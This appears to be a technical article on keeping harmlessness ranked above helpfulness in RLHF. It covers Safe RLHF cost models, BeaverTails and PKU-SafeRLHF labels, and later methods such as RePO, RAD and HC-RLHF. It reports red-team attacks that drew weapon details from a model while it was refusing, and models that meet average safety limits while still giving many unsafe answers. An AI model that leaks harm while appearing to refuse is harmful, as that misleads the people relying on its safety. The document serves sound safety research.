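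When the simulated expert used a single weighted sum, LORI's extra reward barely reduced accuracy. LORI predicted 96.9% of choices, and the single score predicted 97.0%. In another simulation, the expert had ten ordered rewards, but the prediction error stopped falling once LORI used seven. The last three affected too few choices to be distinguished from noise.

#### Liver transplants in the United States

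The second experiment used real decisions. When a donated liver becomes available, giving it to one patient implies a preference over the others on the waiting list. Records from 2019 yielded about 2.45 million such comparisons among 4,070 patients. Hüyük and colleagues estimated each patient's need, which is greater the fewer days the patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit, the number of days a transplant would add. The single score was

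0.0086 × benefit + 0.0137 × need

Its exchange rate is constant, with 1.6 days of benefit making up for one day of need. LORI instead found two rewards:

reward 1 = 0.0001 × benefit + 0.0139 × need, with a threshold of 0.894

reward 2 = 0.0562 × benefit + 0.0002 × need, with a threshold of 1.883

Reward 1 depends almost entirely on need. Hüyük and colleagues report that benefit cannot outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days, which is close to the figure of about 64 days obtained by dividing Reward 1's threshold by 0.0139. Suppose patient A's need is greater by 100 days, but patient B would gain 1,000 more days from the transplant. The single score gives B a more than 99.9% chance of getting the liver, while LORI gives A a 60% chance.

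Hüyük and colleagues go too far in treating "cannot outweigh" as a guarantee that the patient in greater need gets the liver. At a gap of 65 days, the model gives that patient only about an even chance of winning on need alone, rising to 87% at 200 days. Reward 1 also includes a little benefit, so 139 days of benefit can still offset one day of need. The amount of benefit required to offset a day of need rises steeply, which is close to a priority with a threshold but not a strict priority.

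This pattern fits the allocation system, in which the rules offer a liver according to how sick patients are, and clinicians may then decline it and wait for one that would benefit their patient more. The team didn't report which model predicted the allocations better, so the liver data show that the two methods can describe the same choices very differently, but not which description is more accurate.

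### What human raters would add

Simulating choices lets the experimenter know the true order, but the experimenter also decides how mistakes arise. The cancer simulation generates mistakes with LORI's own formula, which favors LORI. The liver allocations are real, but they combine an official ranking with decisions by many clinicians, so they don't show how consistently one person would apply a written priority.

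In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare short clips from a simulated car race, choose one and give a reason, such as the other car driving onto the grass. The reason sets the target probability for the Bradley–Terry loss. If there are several safety reasons, the most severe one is used. The suggested target is 1 for a safety reason and 0.75 for an ordinary one.

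These targets let the developer set the exchange rate almost directly, although neither a target of 1 nor labels without mistakes lead to a finite score gap. Kazantzidis and colleagues report that users' safety reasons can make the driving significantly safer, or reduce the hazard those users care about most, sometimes at the expense of performance or other kinds of safety. However, the users were giving reasons for their own choices and didn't have to put safety first.

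Human choices also respond to features that none of these simulations include. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed data from 1,396 people who said how important seven qualities of a chatbot's responses were to them, including safety and factuality, and then rated 29,347 responses from 1 to 100. Their ratings varied with length and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about. Among responses to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, and the same increase in refusal language with a rating 2.1 points lower.

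People who called a quality more important gave almost no extra weight to the text feature meant to measure it. But most of these features were poor measures, so this doesn't prove that people ignored their own priorities. The safety measure, for example, counted cautious phrases, which had almost no connection with how safe people thought a response was. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of each chatbot, people who had called a quality important did favour the chatbots that others considered strong on it.

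A reward model may learn the visible features that go with raters' choices instead of the quality that the guideline ranks first. If raters dislike the wording of refusals, a model that gives a single score may rate a refusal lower even when harmlessness requires one. The participants, however, were expressing their own tastes and had no guideline to follow. Measuring how well a score preserves a priority under realistic conditions would require human raters who follow a written order of priorities, separate ratings on each criterion, and a held-out set of pairs in which the criteria conflict.

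## How do separate reward and cost models work?

With separate ratings on each criterion, developers can also train two networks instead of one. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, introduced this approach. Its reward model scores only helpfulness. A second network, the cost model, gives higher scores to more harmful responses, with zero as the border between safe and unsafe. Training then maximizes the language model's reward while keeping its average cost under a limit.

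### Decoupled labels

Raters first read each response with its prompt and check it against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, financial crime and self-harm. They mark it safe only if it poses no risk in any category. They then rank the responses to each prompt for harmlessness and, independently, for helpfulness.

In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and explains the legal risks. Response B does more of what the user asked and is better structured. Raters should therefore rank B higher for helpfulness and A higher for harmlessness, and mark A safe and B unsafe, so the labels show that this is a conflict pair.

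The rating instructions grew out of the ones Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote for *BeaverTails*, a dataset from the same research group. Under those instructions, raters are to disregard law and morality when they rank helpfulness, so a more detailed and workable crime plan counts as more helpful. When they rank harmlessness, they must place every safe response above every unsafe one, and they compare degrees of harm only within each of those two groups.

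The two rankings still overlap because the harmlessness ranking partly rewards informative responses. A refusal that adds advice, facts or legal grounds ranks as safer than a bare refusal.

The BeaverTails instructions state that "we do not consider Honesty", except where a false statement bears on personal safety, law or morality. In one example, a user asks what happened on January 6th, and the response is a false account of a Ukrainian election. Raters should mark that response safe. The helpfulness ranking also ignores correctness, so a false answer on a harmless topic might not be penalized in either ranking. A developer who wanted to put honesty first would need a third set of labels.

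### A cost model with a fixed zero

The reward model learns its score, R, from the helpfulness ranking with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The cost model learns its score, C, from the harmlessness ranking and the safety labels together:

cost loss = −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ · C(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ · C(less harmful))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the safety labels of the two responses, +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with the more harmful response as the "winner". The other two terms push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and the costs of safe responses below zero.

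Suppose the cost model gives the unsafe response B a cost of 2 and the safe response A a cost of −1.5. The three terms are 0.03, 0.13 and 0.20, a total of 0.36. Adding 5 to both costs would not change a plain Bradley–Terry loss, or the first term here, because the difference between the costs is still 3.5. But A's cost is now 3.5, on the unsafe side of zero, so the total rises to 3.56.

Dai and colleagues show that the extra terms also fit the Bradley–Terry model. They imagine a response with a cost of zero, exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. Labeling a real response unsafe is then the same as judging it more harmful than the imaginary one, which has probability σ(C), where C is the real response's cost. A cost of 2 therefore means an 88% chance of an unsafe label, and a cost of −3 means about 5%.

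The size of the costs still depends on training, as it does with a single score. In the second and third rounds, the team added a small penalty on the squared scores, which limits how far apart the scores of safe and unsafe responses can get.

### A weight that moves during training

Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Since reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, Dai and colleagues constrain the average instead:

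maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

The number d sets how strict the limit is. With d = 3, the average cost must be −3 or lower. Some responses can still be unsafe when the average meets the limit, so the limit is weaker than a strict priority.

To train under the constraint, the team uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which turns the limit into a penalty:

minimise over the language model, and maximise over λ ≥ 0: −(average reward) + λ · (average cost + d)

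While the average cost is over the limit, the last bracket is positive, so maximising over λ raises the penalty. Once the average cost is below the limit, the bracket is negative and λ falls. Training alternates between the two sides:

1. The language model writes responses, and the reward and cost models score them.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model to raise (R − λC)/(1 + λ), with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.
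3. The multiplier changes according to a moving average of recent costs.

The rule for the third step is

ln(new λ) = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost + d)

where α sets the size of the step. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero.

Dividing by 1 + λ stops the training signal from growing as λ rises. The team also splits the penalty for moving away from the reference model equally between the reward and the cost, so the penalty keeps the same strength at any λ once the two are combined and divided by 1 + λ.

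The following example uses the settings from the team's third round, with λ starting at 1, α = 0.04 and d = 3. The average costs are invented.

| Update | Average cost | Average cost + d | New λ | Share of weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.35 | 57% |
| 3 | −5 | −2 | 1.21 | 55% |

In the first update, ln λ rises from 0 to 0.04 × 1 × 5 = 0.2, so λ becomes e^0.2, or about 1.22. In the second, the average cost is still over the limit, so λ rises again. In the third, the average cost is below the limit, so λ starts to fall.

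These small changes in λ can reverse which of two responses training favours. Suppose A, the refusal in the serial killer example, has a reward of −1 and a cost of −4, while B has a reward of 6 and a cost of 2. With λ = 1, R − λC is 3 for A and 4 for B, so training favours B. With λ = 1.22, it is 3.9 for A and 3.6 for B, so training favours A. If the average cost stayed at −5 for one more update after the third, λ would drop to 1.10 and training would favour B again.

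At any given moment, the language model is training on a weighted sum of reward and cost, and λ determines how much cost counts against reward. λ depends on the average cost over all prompts, and neither the guideline nor the rate of rater lapses sets it directly. The model's behaviour on other requests therefore affects how the serial killer answers compare.

The update rule also makes λ slow to recover from low values, because the size of the step is proportional to λ. An average cost 5 points over the limit raises λ by 22% when λ is 1, but by only 2% when λ is 0.1.

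### Three rounds of training

The team started with Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B trained on 52,000 examples of following instructions. It was convenient because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts. Three rounds of Safe RLHF produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, the latest model wrote three to six responses per prompt, raters labelled them, and the team trained new reward and cost models, then the language model.

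From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model and added the prompts that had worked to the prompt set. In one attack, they asked Beaver-v1 for the ideal murder weapon. It declined, but described suitable weapons while explaining its refusal.

The reward and cost models predicted new labels with these accuracies:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, more helpful response | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% |
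| Cost model, more harmful response | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

The cost model became much worse at telling safe from unsafe responses after the first round. The attacks and the safer language model probably produced more borderline cases. Even in the first round, the cost model ranked about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. The paper doesn't report accuracy on conflict pairs separately.

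On a set of test prompts about safety, raters marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The test set combined prompts written for the 14 categories, prompts from public datasets and a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks.

Human judges and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses. The team converted these judgments into Elo ratings, which use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. In the human comparisons, Beaver-v3 gained 364 points over Alpaca-7B in helpfulness and 238 in harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. In GPT-4's comparisons, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

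GPT-4's harmlessness ratings also reflect helpfulness. According to its prompt, GPT-4 should give higher scores to responses that follow the user's instructions, and responses that are already safe should offer more helpful information. A model's ratings could therefore rise because it had become more forthcoming.

### Fixed weights and other measures of cost

To test whether changing the multiplier during training helped, the team trained other models on R − νC with a fixed weight ν. Weights of 0.01, 0.5, 5, 10 and 100 improved one criterion but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still rated the resulting models below Safe RLHF's.

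Two problems weaken this comparison. Safe RLHF divides the combined score by 1 + λ, but the formula for the fixed weights omits this division. If the team trained on that formula as written, a weight of 100 would also have made the penalty for moving away from the reference model almost negligible. That could explain some of the poor results at high weights, though not those at 1 and 2. The team also tried no weights between 1 and 2, and λ might have been in that range for most of a successful run.

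The BeaverTails paper tests other ways to measure cost, and includes a model trained on a single score. Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each trained model with Alpaca-7B:

| Training signal | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model and cost model | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Reward model and highest of 14 harm classifiers | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Reward model and average of 14 harm classifiers | 69.43% | 59.07% |
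| One score, from labels that mix both criteria | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| One score, from Anthropic's HH-RLHF labels | 64.93% | 66.21% |

The methods in the first three rows use a moving multiplier. In the second and third, a classifier for each category of harm estimates the probability that a response falls into it, and those probabilities replace the cost model. Their average is a particularly poor measure of harm, because a response that certainly belongs to one category and to none of the other 13 averages only 0.07, however dangerous it is. Ji and colleagues note that a response in several categories is not necessarily worse than a response in one.

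Both versions that used classifiers did worse on harmlessness than the single score trained on mixed labels, so separating the two criteria was not enough on its own. The harmlessness ranking seems to have contributed a lot, perhaps because it distinguishes degrees of harm among responses with the same safety label.

### Single labels for the same responses

The most relevant comparison for a single score is Dai and colleagues' experiment with mixed labels. Raters gave one overall preference for each pair of first-round responses. The researchers trained a single reward model on these preferences and used it to train a language model in the conventional way. The language model became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

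In the row for mixed labels in the BeaverTails results, Safe RLHF won 20.5 percentage points more of its comparisons on helpfulness and 13.9 points more on harmlessness. The two papers probably describe the same run, since their reward models have the same accuracy (78.13%) and their cost models classify the same share of responses correctly (95.62%). The BeaverTails figures therefore add detail about that experiment but don't independently confirm its results.

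Several things changed at once in that experiment, because Safe RLHF had separate rankings, safety labels, a second network and a moving multiplier. The models trained with fixed weights would be a closer match for the model trained on a single score, since neither uses a moving multiplier. Dai and colleagues plot results for both but don't discuss how they compare.

The experiment also did not test a strict priority. Raters combined helpfulness and harmlessness into one judgement, and neither paper describes a rule that put harmlessness first. The weak result on harmlessness could come from the raters' trade-offs, the single score, or both.

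#### How often raters agreed

Dai and colleagues also argue that decoupled labels are more consistent. Raters agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements, but on only 61.65% of overall preferences. If raters would agree half the time by guessing, these figures are 38%, 33% and 23% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

BeaverTails weakens this argument. In its larger release, raters agreed on 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons. These average 61.65%, exactly the rate Dai and colleagues report for overall preferences. The match may be a coincidence, and the responses in one dataset may be harder to compare than those in the other. But these figures mean that decoupled labels don't reliably raise agreement above the level reached with single labels.

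Raters agreed on whether a response was safe 81.68% of the time, much more often than they agreed on either ranking. This yes-or-no label sets the cost model's zero point.

The researchers also checked samples of the labels and approved at least 90% of the decoupled labels but fewer than 80% of the single ones. Practice may explain part of this gap. According to Ji and colleagues, the researchers rejected every batch of BeaverTails labels in the first two weeks, and their agreement with the raters took two months to rise from 60–70% to 88–92%. Having raters settle the safety label before they ranked anything raised agreement by about 15%. If the raters had no comparable training for single labels, one would expect a lower approval rate for those labels.

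### BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

The larger release of BeaverTails has 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 different prompt-response pairs, an average of more than three labels each. Raters marked 55% as unsafe. This release also has 361,903 comparisons for helpfulness and the same number for harmlessness. The experiments used a smaller release with 30,207 prompt-response pairs, each labelled by one rater.

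*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor dataset with 265,000 labelled prompt-response pairs and 166,800 comparisons. Its labels cover 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. For example, moderate harm may need action by a government or a professional agency, while severe harm affects whole groups and needs a national or international response. Raters saw GPT-4's suggested labels and its reasons for them before deciding on their own.

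PKU-SafeRLHF also includes labels that most datasets of this kind lack. For some pairs, raters weighed helpfulness against harmlessness themselves and gave a single preference. PKU-Alignment's Hugging Face collection, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), lists 81,100 of these comparisons. The paper doesn't state a rule for the trade-off, so nobody can tell which of these labels are priority violations.

The helpfulness instructions also changed. They now put accuracy first, whereas BeaverTails told raters to set correctness aside. Raters may also have let safety affect their helpfulness rankings. In one printed example, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. Response A explains how to use an intermediary, and Response B warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. The dataset ranks B higher on both criteria. Under the BeaverTails instructions, A should have won on helpfulness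 because it gives the user a plan. Labels like this one turn a conflict pair into an easy pair, in which one response is better on both criteria.

Another example shows why safety labels are not enough. Two responses explain how to break into a government database, and both are labeled unsafe with severe harm. If a guideline only distinguished safe from unsafe, they would tie on safety, and the more detailed one would win because it ranks higher for helpfulness. The separate harmlessness ranking places the more detailed one lower.

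Ji, Hong and colleagues took three language models based on the first three generations of Llama and trained them on each kind of label. They used one reward model for the single preferences and Safe RLHF for the decoupled ones. The table shows how often each trained model beat its original version.

| Base model | Criterion | Single labels | Decoupled labels | Decoupled BeaverTails labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
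| Alpaca 1 | Helpfulness | 81.4% | 87.3% | 76.8% |
| Alpaca 1 | Harmlessness | 86.1% | 86.5% | 83.7% |
| Alpaca 2 | Helpfulness | 84.3% | 87.4% | 78.7% |
| Alpaca 2 | Harmlessness | 88.6% | 94.0% | 63.8% |
| Alpaca 3 | Helpfulness | 82.5% | 87.8% | 74.9% |
| Alpaca 3 | Harmlessness | 86.8% | 92.5% | 77.1% |

Decoupled labels with Safe RLHF did better in all six comparisons, but by much less than in the earlier experiment. The harmlessness lead was 5.4 points for Alpaca 2, 5.7 for Alpaca 3 and only 0.4 for Alpaca 1, the same kind of model that had a 13.9-point lead in BeaverTails. The prompts, responses and labelling process had all changed, so it is hard to say why the gap shrank. One possible reason is that the single labels were more consistent.

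More surprisingly, the last column shows that models trained on the new dataset's single labels beat their original versions more often than models trained on BeaverTails' decoupled labels did, on both criteria and for all three base models. This is partly because BeaverTails' responses came only from Alpaca 1, so they were a poorer match for the later two models. But the single labels also did better for Alpaca 1. In these experiments, the choice of dataset mattered more than whether the labels were decoupled.

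Since the group collected both decoupled and single labels for shared pairs, the dataset could show more directly how much priority people give harmlessness when no guideline tells them to. The decoupled labels identify the conflict pairs, and the single labels show which response raters chose when they had to make the trade-off. The relevant measure would be the share of conflict pairs in which raters chose the more harmful response, which the paper doesn't report.

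#### Does zero mark the right border?

Ji, Hong and colleagues asked people to grade the safety of responses and compared the grades with the cost model's scores. Grades of 3 and below counted as unsafe. The model's border between safe and unsafe responses, a cost of zero, fell between grades 3 and 4, about where people would put it.

The cost model's boundary between safe and unsafe responses would be different under a different guideline. *CourtGuard* (2026) applied stricter rules to PKU-SafeRLHF and found that some of the labels flipped. Most of the flipped labels were for borderline responses that stated facts neutrally but could still help someone do harm. The differences were systematic, so collecting more labels under the original guideline would not remove them.

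The cost model loss printed in the PKU-SafeRLHF paper has the two safety terms but omits the comparison between the responses, although the text describes a pairwise comparison with safety terms added. This is probably a misprint, so anyone building a cost model from the paper should check the formula. The printed version would train an ordinary safety classifier, and Dai and colleagues found that using a classifier's output as the cost improved harmlessness much less than using a cost model trained with both parts.

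### Tests by later work

Later papers have mostly changed the method instead of repeating the original experiment. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that read images as well as text, and reports a better balance of helpfulness and safety than single-objective methods. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps much of the training procedure but replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is over the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes other successors that use a stricter constraint or don't use reinforcement learning.

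Those changes concern the constraint and the training algorithm, so they add little evidence about the effect of the labels. The direct comparisons of decoupled and single labels come from the Peking University group, and each comparison changed the algorithm along with the labels. To isolate the effect of the labels, another team could use the shared pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF to train one language model on the single preferences and another on a fixed weighted sum of reward and cost.

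## Does a constraint keep the priority better than one score?

Unlike a single score with a fixed exchange rate, a constraint can stop a gain in helpfulness from making up for extra harm. But the usual constraint limits only the average harm score, so a language model can meet it and still write many unsafe responses. Later methods reduce this problem, but they all depend on how accurately the cost model scores harm.

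### How training magnifies a score gap

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact form of the language model that best balances a high score against closeness to the reference model:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A little algebra shows why this is the best solution. For any language model π, the training objective for prompt x equals

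β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every π. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so no other language model does better.

In the example about someone else's email account, the working method scored 0.747 higher than the refusal in one set of fitted scores. Suppose the reference model writes these two responses equally often and β is 0.25. Training then multiplies the odds of the working method by e^(0.747/0.25), or about 20, so the language model writes it about 95% of the time. The reward model predicted that only 68% of raters would choose it. The two percentages would match if β were 1.

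The reference model can offset some of this. If it wrote 99 refusals for every working method, the trained model would write the working method about 17% of the time. A small β also magnifies the difference between scores when they are in the correct order. When the data included direct comparisons of the two responses, the fitted model predicted that 83% of raters would choose the refusal. With β at 0.25 and equal reference probabilities, the trained model would write the working method about 0.2% of the time.

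### How much risk a score accepts

Training maximises the average score, so the score also determines how much risk of harm is worth taking. Suppose a harmful response scores 10 points lower than a harmless one. If a new way of answering gains one point of helpfulness but leads to harm with probability p, the average score changes by 1 − 10p, and training favours the change whenever p is below 10%. A penalty of 1,000 points lowers that limit to 0.1%, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

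A strict priority that compares the chance of harm first accepts no extra risk of harm. This violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The axiom requires that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be a detailed harmless answer, B a brief harmless answer and C a harmful one. Under the strict priority, any gamble that might produce C is worse than B, and a gamble that can't produce C is just A, which is better than B, so no gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

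When harm is a yes-or-no label, the score 11 × harmlessness + helpfulness keeps harmlessness strictly first among individual responses. But one point of helpfulness can still make up for a 9% chance of harm.

Few developers would want to rule out every risk, since the result would be like the robot that refuses to drive out for coffee. But with a Bradley–Terry score, the acceptable risk oddly depends on how often raters lapse. With the earlier score gaps of 2.94 for safety, based on a 5% lapse rate, and 1.10 for one step of helpfulness, that step justifies up to a 37% chance of harm. With a 1% lapse rate, the limit falls to 24%. The raters never compared risks, so their labels contain no judgement about what chance of harm is acceptable.

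Munos and colleagues give an example in which the language model with the higher average score is not the one people prefer, even though the Bradley–Terry model predicts every choice correctly. Three responses have scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. One language model always writes the middle response and averages 0.69. Another writes the worst response two thirds of the time and the best one third of the time, and averages 0.73. But people would prefer the first model's response in 50 out of 99 comparisons. The margin is small, and the conflict arises only because a restriction prevents a language model from always writing the best response. In practice, requiring a model to stay close to a reference model can impose a similar restriction.

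### When raters are nearly unanimous

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that near-certain preferences weaken the pull towards the reference model. When labels are unanimous, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, so the losing response gets a probability of zero, whatever the value of β and however often the reference model produced it.

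A strict priority requires raters to agree on safety comparisons, but they can also agree by chance. If 80% of people would choose A over B, three raters have about an even chance of all choosing A. The gap between two scores also grows quickly near certainty, because it measures log odds. Raising A's winning rate from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much to the gap as raising it from 50% to 91%.

According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, standard RLHF suffers less from this because regularisation keeps the reward model from fitting unanimous labels exactly. Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection. They propose replacing the log odds with the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1.

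Their remedy would also limit how strictly the language model follows a priority. Suppose a safe and an unsafe response appear equally often in the data and in the reference model, and raters always choose the safe one. If comparing a response with itself counts as half a win, the safe response wins 75% of the time on average and the unsafe one 25%. With a penalty weight of 0.25, the language model would still write the unsafe response 12% of the time.

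### What a threshold changes

While the multiplier λ stays fixed, constrained training is the same as training on a weighted sum. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proves that the ideal language model then has the same form as before, with r − λc in place of r, where c is the cost. The two methods differ in how they arrive at λ.

Suppose a prompt has two responses, which the reference model writes equally often, and β is 1. Response A is a refusal with reward 0 and cost −3. Response B is an unsafe answer with reward 3 and cost 2. The limit on average cost determines how often the language model may write B, and that share determines λ.

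| Limit on average cost | Share of B | λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0 |
| 0 | 60% | 0.52 |
| −2 | 20% | 0.88 |
| −2.9 | 2% | 1.38 |

A limit of −3 would rule out B altogether, but no finite λ is enough to achieve that.

A constraint has an advantage when B becomes more helpful. Suppose B's reward rises from 3 to 6. With λ fixed at 0.52, the language model would write B 97% of the time. With a limit of zero on the average cost, λ rises to 1.12 and the model still writes B 60% of the time, so the extra helpfulness doesn't lead to more harm.

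Rater lapses also matter less here than in a single score, because the developer's limit sets the exchange rate between reward and cost. If lapses or training settings halved every cost, λ would double and B's share would stay at 60%, because the average cost would still reach zero at that share. This holds only if the limit is zero and the errors don't shift the zero point of the cost scale.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes λ as a "shadow price", an economist's term for the gain from relaxing a limit slightly. If a language model already meets the limit without a penalty, λ is zero and training gives no weight to further safety.

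A strict priority would keep reducing harm before it considered helpfulness. Suppose a developer has to choose between three trained language models:

| Language model | Average cost | Average reward | Reward − cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −6 | 2 | 8 |
| Y | −1 | 5 | 6 |
| Z | 0.5 | 9 | 8.5 |

A weighted sum with λ = 1 picks Z, the most harmful. A constraint with a limit of zero picks Y, the more helpful of the two that meet the limit. A strict priority picks X because it is the least harmful.

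Whether Y or X is better depends on the guideline. If raters only had to avoid unsafe responses, caution beyond the safety threshold has no value and may produce needless refusals. If they had to prefer the more harmless response even when both were safe, the constraint leaves out part of the guideline.

### When safe responses offset unsafe ones

Suppose a language model answers two prompts, and its responses have costs of −3 and 2. The average cost is −0.5, so the constraint holds even though the second response is unsafe. For the same reason, a limit of zero in the earlier example let the model write an unsafe answer 60% of the time.

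A language model can meet a limit on its average harmfulness score while still giving many unsafe responses, because its safer responses offset them. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". One of its experiments started with a model whose average score already met the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make the model safer.

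Their method, RePO, replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging, so a very safe response can't cancel an unsafe one. In the two-prompt example, the average becomes (0 + 2)/2 = 1, and the penalty applies. For each batch of responses, the method works as follows:

1. The cost model divides the responses into safe ones, with costs of zero or less, and unsafe ones.
2. For safe responses, training raises only the reward.
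3. For unsafe responses, training raises (reward − λ × cost)/(1 + λ).
4. The weight λ increases in proportion to the average of the rectified costs, up to a fixed maximum.

Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, this λ never falls. The method comes close to the softened priority, in which a response must first be safe enough and is then judged on helpfulness, but a finite λ still lets a large reward make up for a small positive cost.

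Peng and colleagues trained two small language models and measured the share of safe responses with a cost model and with GPT-4:

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | No further training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Basic instruction training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
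| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Under Safe RLHF, a model's average cost can be below the border even when many of its responses are unsafe. The Llama model's average cost was almost 7 points below the border, yet the cost model marked nearly a quarter of its responses as unsafe. RePO produced more safe responses than Safe RLHF from both starting models. It also slightly raised the average reward, while Safe RLHF lowered it.

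Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of rectification alone, but RePO also lowered the average cost by 5.5 points more than Safe RLHF did for Llama. Some of its advantage may therefore come from a heavier penalty, which Safe RLHF could also have had with a stricter limit. The training and the main evaluation used the same cost model, which probably makes every trained model look safer than it is. GPT-4 marked far fewer responses as safe, but it judged a different mix of prompts, so the gap between the two columns doesn't directly measure the cost model's errors. RePO did better than Safe RLHF by both measures.

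### Limits on the worst responses

Another remedy is to constrain the whole range of costs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called RAD, which compares the trained model's costs with those of the reference model. It sorts both sets of costs and compares them rank by rank, from lowest to highest. If the trained model's cost is no higher at any rank, its costs have first-order stochastic dominance over the reference model's, with lower costs counting as better.

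The training constraint is weaker than that. It averages the improvements across all ranks, counting any rank where the trained model is worse as zero, and requires the average to reach a set amount. Suppose the reference model's costs are −1 and 3, and the trained model's are −21 and 4. The improvements are 20 and 0, which average 10, the amount the experiments required. The constraint holds even though the unsafe response has become more harmful.

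Chittepu and colleagues recognise that the method's guarantee is weaker when some ranks get worse, and report that such cases usually become less common during training. They also offer versions that give more weight to high costs. One uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages only the worst outcomes, so an improvement among responses that were already safe no longer counts.

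The results suggest that the weighting matters more than comparing whole ranges. On test prompts from BeaverTails, the cost model marked 93% of the Safe RLHF model's responses as safe, compared with 97% for the CVaR version. Three other versions that emphasise high costs reached about 96%. The version with equal weights reached 92%, and one that concentrates on a single rank reached 88%, with large differences between runs. The paper's general claim that RAD produces more safe responses therefore doesn't hold for every version.

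The CVaR model had a higher average cost than the Safe RLHF model even though more of its responses were safe. A developer who compared only the averages would have chosen the model with fewer safe responses. The CVaR model also won fewer comparisons on helpfulness, so some of the extra safety came with a loss of helpfulness.

The team then tested the models on HarmBench, a collection of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best evidence for RAD came from two of the versions that emphasise high costs. One beat Safe RLHF in 28% of comparisons and lost 20%, and the other won 30% and lost 21%, with ties in the rest. The CVaR version's lead was small compared with the variation between its three runs, and the equal-weight version lost slightly more often than it won.

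### Guarantees about the average

A language model can also break the limit because its developers tested it on too few responses. The average cost may be below the limit in a small sample but above it for all prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with HC-RLHF:

1. They set aside some of the prompts for a final test.
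2. They train on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a margin for uncertainty to the average cost.
3. They run the trained model on the reserved prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost.
4. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

If the developer chooses a confidence level of 90%, the method returns a model that breaks the limit at most 10% of the time. This assumes that the average of the test costs follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples. It also assumes that users' later prompts resemble the test prompts, which would not hold for people trying to provoke harmful answers.

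The team ran HC-RLHF 30 times with a limit of zero and found no failures. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs would all succeed about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. In another test with five stricter limits, HC-RLHF met them all, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12, but the team ran each setting only once. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 also preferred HC-RLHF's responses to Safe RLHF's, by 46% to 29% on harmlessness and 55% to 30% on helpfulness.

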